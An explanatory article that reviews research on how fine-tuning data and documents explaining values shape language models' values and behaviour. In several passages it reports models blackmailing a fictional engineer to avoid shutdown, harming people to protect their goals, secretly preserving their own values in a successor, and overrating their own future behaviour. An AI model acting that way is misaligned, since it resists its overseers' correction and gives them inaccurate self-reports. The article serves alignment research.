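Fine-tuning a model on harmless-looking opinions can shift its views on other topics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on left- or right-leaning material about a restricted topic, such as economics. When asked what it thought about Black people, one right-leaning model answered that remaining disparities "primarily reflect differences in acquired skills and preferences rather than ongoing discrimination". Some left-leaning models became open to political violence. Even fine-tuning on musical taste produced ideological shifts. The paper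 presents these answers as extreme cases, so they don't show how the models usually responded.

These results contradict the claim that only style is easy to change. Betley and colleagues' dataset contained no opinions about dictators, but it changed what the model favoured in conversations unlike its fine-tuning data, which is a strict test of values. The counting argument, which seemed to place values somewhere between style and facts, leaves out what the model has already learned. A new fact has to be in the training data, but the model has already encountered conservatives, socialists and criminals in pretraining, so a small dataset can make it more likely to respond like one of them.

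The same mechanism makes it hard to change one value without changing others. A developer may write 6,000 examples to teach a model one opinion, but those examples are also evidence about their author's other opinions. A model trained to favour low taxes could end up also expressing views on race that the developer never considered. A test that covers only taxes would not detect those views.

Mixing in ordinary data can weaken these side effects. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models fine-tuned on an equal mixture of harmful advice and ordinary chat became significantly misaligned, giving bad answers 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers in a dataset were wrong, but with code, it appeared only when three quarters of the data was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5%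 of the data was bad, a level at which they found no misaligned answers in their tests.

The change is also easy to reverse, at least in part. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Fine-tuning it on 120 correct answers about health instead reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code.

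## Training on documents that explain values

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one motive. A chatbot that learns to refuse a request could be learning honesty, obedience or caution, and the examples alone don't determine which. Some developers therefore also train models on documents that explain the values behind the behaviour, usually before chat training. These documents can change what a model chooses, but most of the favourable evidence comes from the people who developed the methods. An outside group found that a few contrary examples could undo much of the effect.

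### Eighty answers

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-3 on 80 questions with answers written to reflect stated values. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. A professional writer drafted the answers. For example, the model was supposed to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty, so the answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. Only ten of the questions targeted subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly. The other 70 covered broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

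The pair tested versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored how well it matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 answers did significantly better than the originals on all eight subjects, and the improvement was greater in larger models. Their answers also scored lower than the originals' on software that detects toxic language, and the control models' scores fell in between. On most capability tests, the largest model stayed within 1% of the original's accuracy.

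The test used questions and answers but the control passages didn't, so some of the advantage over the control models may come from format. The test questions also covered the same eight subjects. The raters judged only what the models wrote, so the ratings show that the models expressed the positions, but not that they would act on them.

The results for word associations were more mixed, because fine-tuning removed some biases but introduced other, unintended ones. Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete sentences about groups of people and recorded the most common descriptive word for each group. For Jewish people, the original models produced derogatory words, while the models trained on the 80 answers instead produced "Intelligence", which is a different stereotype. For Muslims, the top word in the largest model changed from "Brotherhood", a reference to Islamism, to "Heterosexual".

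### Stories about AI

Later researchers trained models on documents instead of answers, and focused on how an AI should behave rather than on values in general. Pretraining text contains much about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research on how models might deceive people. A chatbot that learns from this text how AIs behave might behave the same way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. Geodesic Research, which proposes the method, ran the project. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus generated documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes decisions, while the other's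 showed AIs behaving well and included their reasons for avoiding the alternative.

The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values. The added documents described situations similar to 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents for each. The remaining questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action, the one their developers wouldn't want, at these rates:

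| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions the documents hadn't covered. Most of the benefit also remained after later training. After identical chat training, and with a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

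The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the documents, because the safety examples in the chat training mostly covered misuse, such as requests for toxic text, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. The documents reduced average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment.

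The documents also worked when added late in training. When the team added them only in the last 1% of training before the chat stage, using about a tenth as many tokens, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

After chat training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, which fits the theory badly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports something similar. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on roughly 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good documents, and another copy on the bad ones. It then trained both copies, and a third that had received neither set, on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

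On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on either set of documents usually behaved at least as well as the copy trained without them, and the good set had no consistent advantage over the bad one. In tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks, the three copies did equally well on average.

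OpenAI suggests that either kind of document makes alignment more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily from its rewards. It also raises the less welcome possibility that the documents help a model recognise when someone is testing it. Under either explanation, the subject of the stories mattered more than their moral. But OpenAI tried only one collection of documents and did not mix it with other text, so a different collection might work better.

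### One refusal, two reasons

A document can also explain why an assistant behaves as it does. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to refuse to invent hotel reviews. One copy of the model first trains on documents in which a chatbot refuses because readers would be deceived. Another trains on documents in which it refuses because the review site's rules forbid it. Both copies then train on the same examples of refusals, which give no reason. If each copy has learned the value in its documents, they should respond to new requests as follows:

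| New request | Copy that values honesty | Copy that values following rules |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a review for a site that bans invented reviews | Refuses | Refuses |
| Invent a review for a site that allows them | Refuses | Helps |
| Polish an employee's honest, openly labelled review for a site that bans staff reviews | Helps | Refuses |
| Polish a guest's honest review for a site that allows it | Helps | Helps |

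The two values lead to different behavior only on the second and third requests. A developer who tested only the first and last would see perfect behavior from both copies but learn nothing about their motives. Asking each copy why it refuses wouldn't help much, because its training documents supplied the answer.

Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind. They call their method model spec midtraining, after the specifications in which developers set out how a model should behave. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same examples favouring cream cheese. They had first trained one copy on documents that connected this preference with affordability, and the other on documents that connected it with America. The unseen cases were therefore questions about affordability and about America, which a preference for cream cheese does not help to answer.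 According to Google DeepMind's summary of the work, the documents shaped how the models generalised from their examples.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. Most of them work at Arcadia Impact, and none helped to develop the method. They added copies that had read the documents but never trained on the cheese examples, because documents that praise America might make a model pro-American on their own. If T is how strongly a model shows the trait, the question is whether the documents and the examples achieve more together than their separate effects add up to:

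$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{examples only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither}) > 0$$

In the hotel case, suppose a copy with no special training refuses to invent a review for the permissive site 30% of the time. The examples alone raise this to 40%, the documents alone to 50%, and the two together to 80%. The result is 80 − 40 − 50 + 30 = 20 points, so the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. If the two together had raised the rate to only 60%, the result would be zero, and the documents would only have added their own effect.

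Baines and colleagues tested six models on two traits and found six clearly positive effects, one marginal effect and five they couldn't distinguish from zero. The effects also varied by trait, with Mistral's Nemo showing the largest effect for affordability and none for America, and Llama showing the reverse. The documents often changed attitudes by themselves, which is useful to a developer but isn't the effect the method is meant to produce.

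A test of behavior supported the method more strongly. Li and colleagues also trained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on documents and nearly 10,000 example answers, then tested them in scenarios where a model could protect itself or its goals by harming people. Baines and colleagues retested the published models and got nearly the same results. The older model, Qwen2.5, misbehaved 67% of the time before this training, 48% after training on the examples alone and 3% after training on both. For Qwen3, the rates were 51%, 14% and 11%, so adding the documents made little difference.

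### A charter for merchant ships

Baines and colleagues then built their own test, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. The model works as a dispatcher in an invented trading world and chooses a crew for each voyage. They trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, under which work goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and another on documents about dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both models on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter's choice was always also the cheapest crew.

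When the two rules called for different crews, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on documents about profit. So when the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined which rule the model followed.

The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model took the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. The contrary examples totaled under 100,000 tokens, compared with 190 million tokens of documents.

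The Bayes' rule account of fine-tuning makes this less surprising. The 8,028 ambiguous examples fit either motive equally well, so the only evidence about motive in the fine-tuning data comes from the other 164 examples, all of which are evidence against the motive described in the documents.

Documents gave the Qwen models more protection. With 2% contrary examples, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65% if it hadn't. With 20% contrary examples, the model trained on the documents misbehaved as often as the original model. Qwen3 didn't return to its original rate of misbehavior until 80% of the examples were contrary.

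Training on documents is also supposed to guide a model in situations that the fine-tuning examples leave out. To test this, the team fine-tuned models on examples that used only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about them, and 19% if it hadn't. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed the two clauses being applied. Much of the apparent benefit of explanation therefore came from examples inside the documents.

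The team mostly trained one model per condition, and choosing crews for ships is very different from moral judgement. Baines and colleagues also expect that the large AI companies have better methods than the public ones the team used.

### Trials on Gemini and Claude

Two of those companies have published trials on their own chatbots, though neither discloses the models' sizes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed traits it wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have. It then generated documents, such as emails, research papers and Reddit threads, from a world where Gemini has those traits. It also generated chat examples in which the assistant shows the traits while answering difficult requests for advice.

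The team tested the trained models in situations unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist while another model, playing a client, tried to make it endorse increasingly strange delusions. In another, the model had to reach a target without breaking the rules it had been given. Chat fine-tuning improved behaviour on all four tests. Training on the documents improved behaviour on most of them, often adding to the effect of the chat examples, but the documents were much harder to get right. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, and the documents often damaged the model's other abilities, though general performance in the final versions was mostly unchanged.

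The model also picked up unwanted habits from the chat examples. The team wrote examples in which the assistant asks for clarification of vague requests, and the model began asking for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". Many other examples opened by validating the user's feelings. When the team removed these and retrained the model, such openings fell from 26% of its answers to 20%, but it resisted the client's delusions about as well as before.

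Anthropic uses documents that explain values to train Claude. *Claude's new constitution* introduces the constitution, a long description of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind this approach. Three of the researchers also worked on model spec midtraining. Anthropic had found that Claude would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and the team tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to prevent this.

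The team first trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted similar temptations, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with a system prompt that encouraged the model to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed that prompt before training. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The model resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, so the further improvement most likely came from the reasons included in the new answers.

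In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice achieved about the same result as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which is more important because training on the test's scenarios can hide a problem without solving it.

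Kutasov and colleagues also trained on generated texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail, and the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning. But 19% is still high, and they don't know which features of the stories mattered. Training on advice led to a lower rate, but it was measured on different tests, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

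### What models say and what they do

A model can learn to describe a value without acting on it. Google DeepMind asked models open questions, such as "What are three important values?", and scored how well the answers matched its list of traits. Training on documents improved these scores much more than chat fine-tuning did. But the early versions trained on documents didn't reliably show the traits in conversation, though they could name them.

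Baines and colleagues found a wider gap between a model's stated values and its behavior. After training on the 2% of contrary examples, their largest charter model usually hired the cheapest crew. It still discussed the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the model trained only on ambiguous examples, so interviews alone couldn't have distinguished the two.

Training with a reward signal had a similar effect in a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. Reading about the charter made the model 34 points more likely to follow it when the team fine-tuned the model on example answers, but only 8 points more likely when they rewarded correct choices instead. Some versions wrote out their reasoning first, and these sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew.

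Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Among the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on constitution documents, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have separately improved recall and reduced blackmail. The team also noticed that a model answered differently when asked "what do you think" instead of "what does Claude think". The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Training could therefore teach a model what Claude values without giving the model those values.

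*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest comparison of what models say they will do with what they actually do. Using nine existing tests of behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve model configurations from six companies to predict how often they would misbehave, or give in to pressure, under various conditions. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and the measured rates was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

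Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar used the same questions to ask about "capable AI agents in general", the model's answers correlated slightly better with its own behaviour, at 0.28. The models' predictions evidently reflected some information about how AI assistants behave, but little about each model in particular. Their predictions about themselves were also too favourable, with harmful behaviour predicted about 15 percentage points less often than for AI agents in general. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user objected, whatever the subject.

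Blandfort and Pawar didn't compare models trained with and without documents about values, so their results don't show that such training fails. They cite earlier studies in which stated values predicted behaviour in particular settings, and others that found persistent gaps between the two. They object to both groups of studies that a model's stated values can match its behaviour because the model describes AI assistants in general and happens to resemble them. They also tried fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before fine-tuning.
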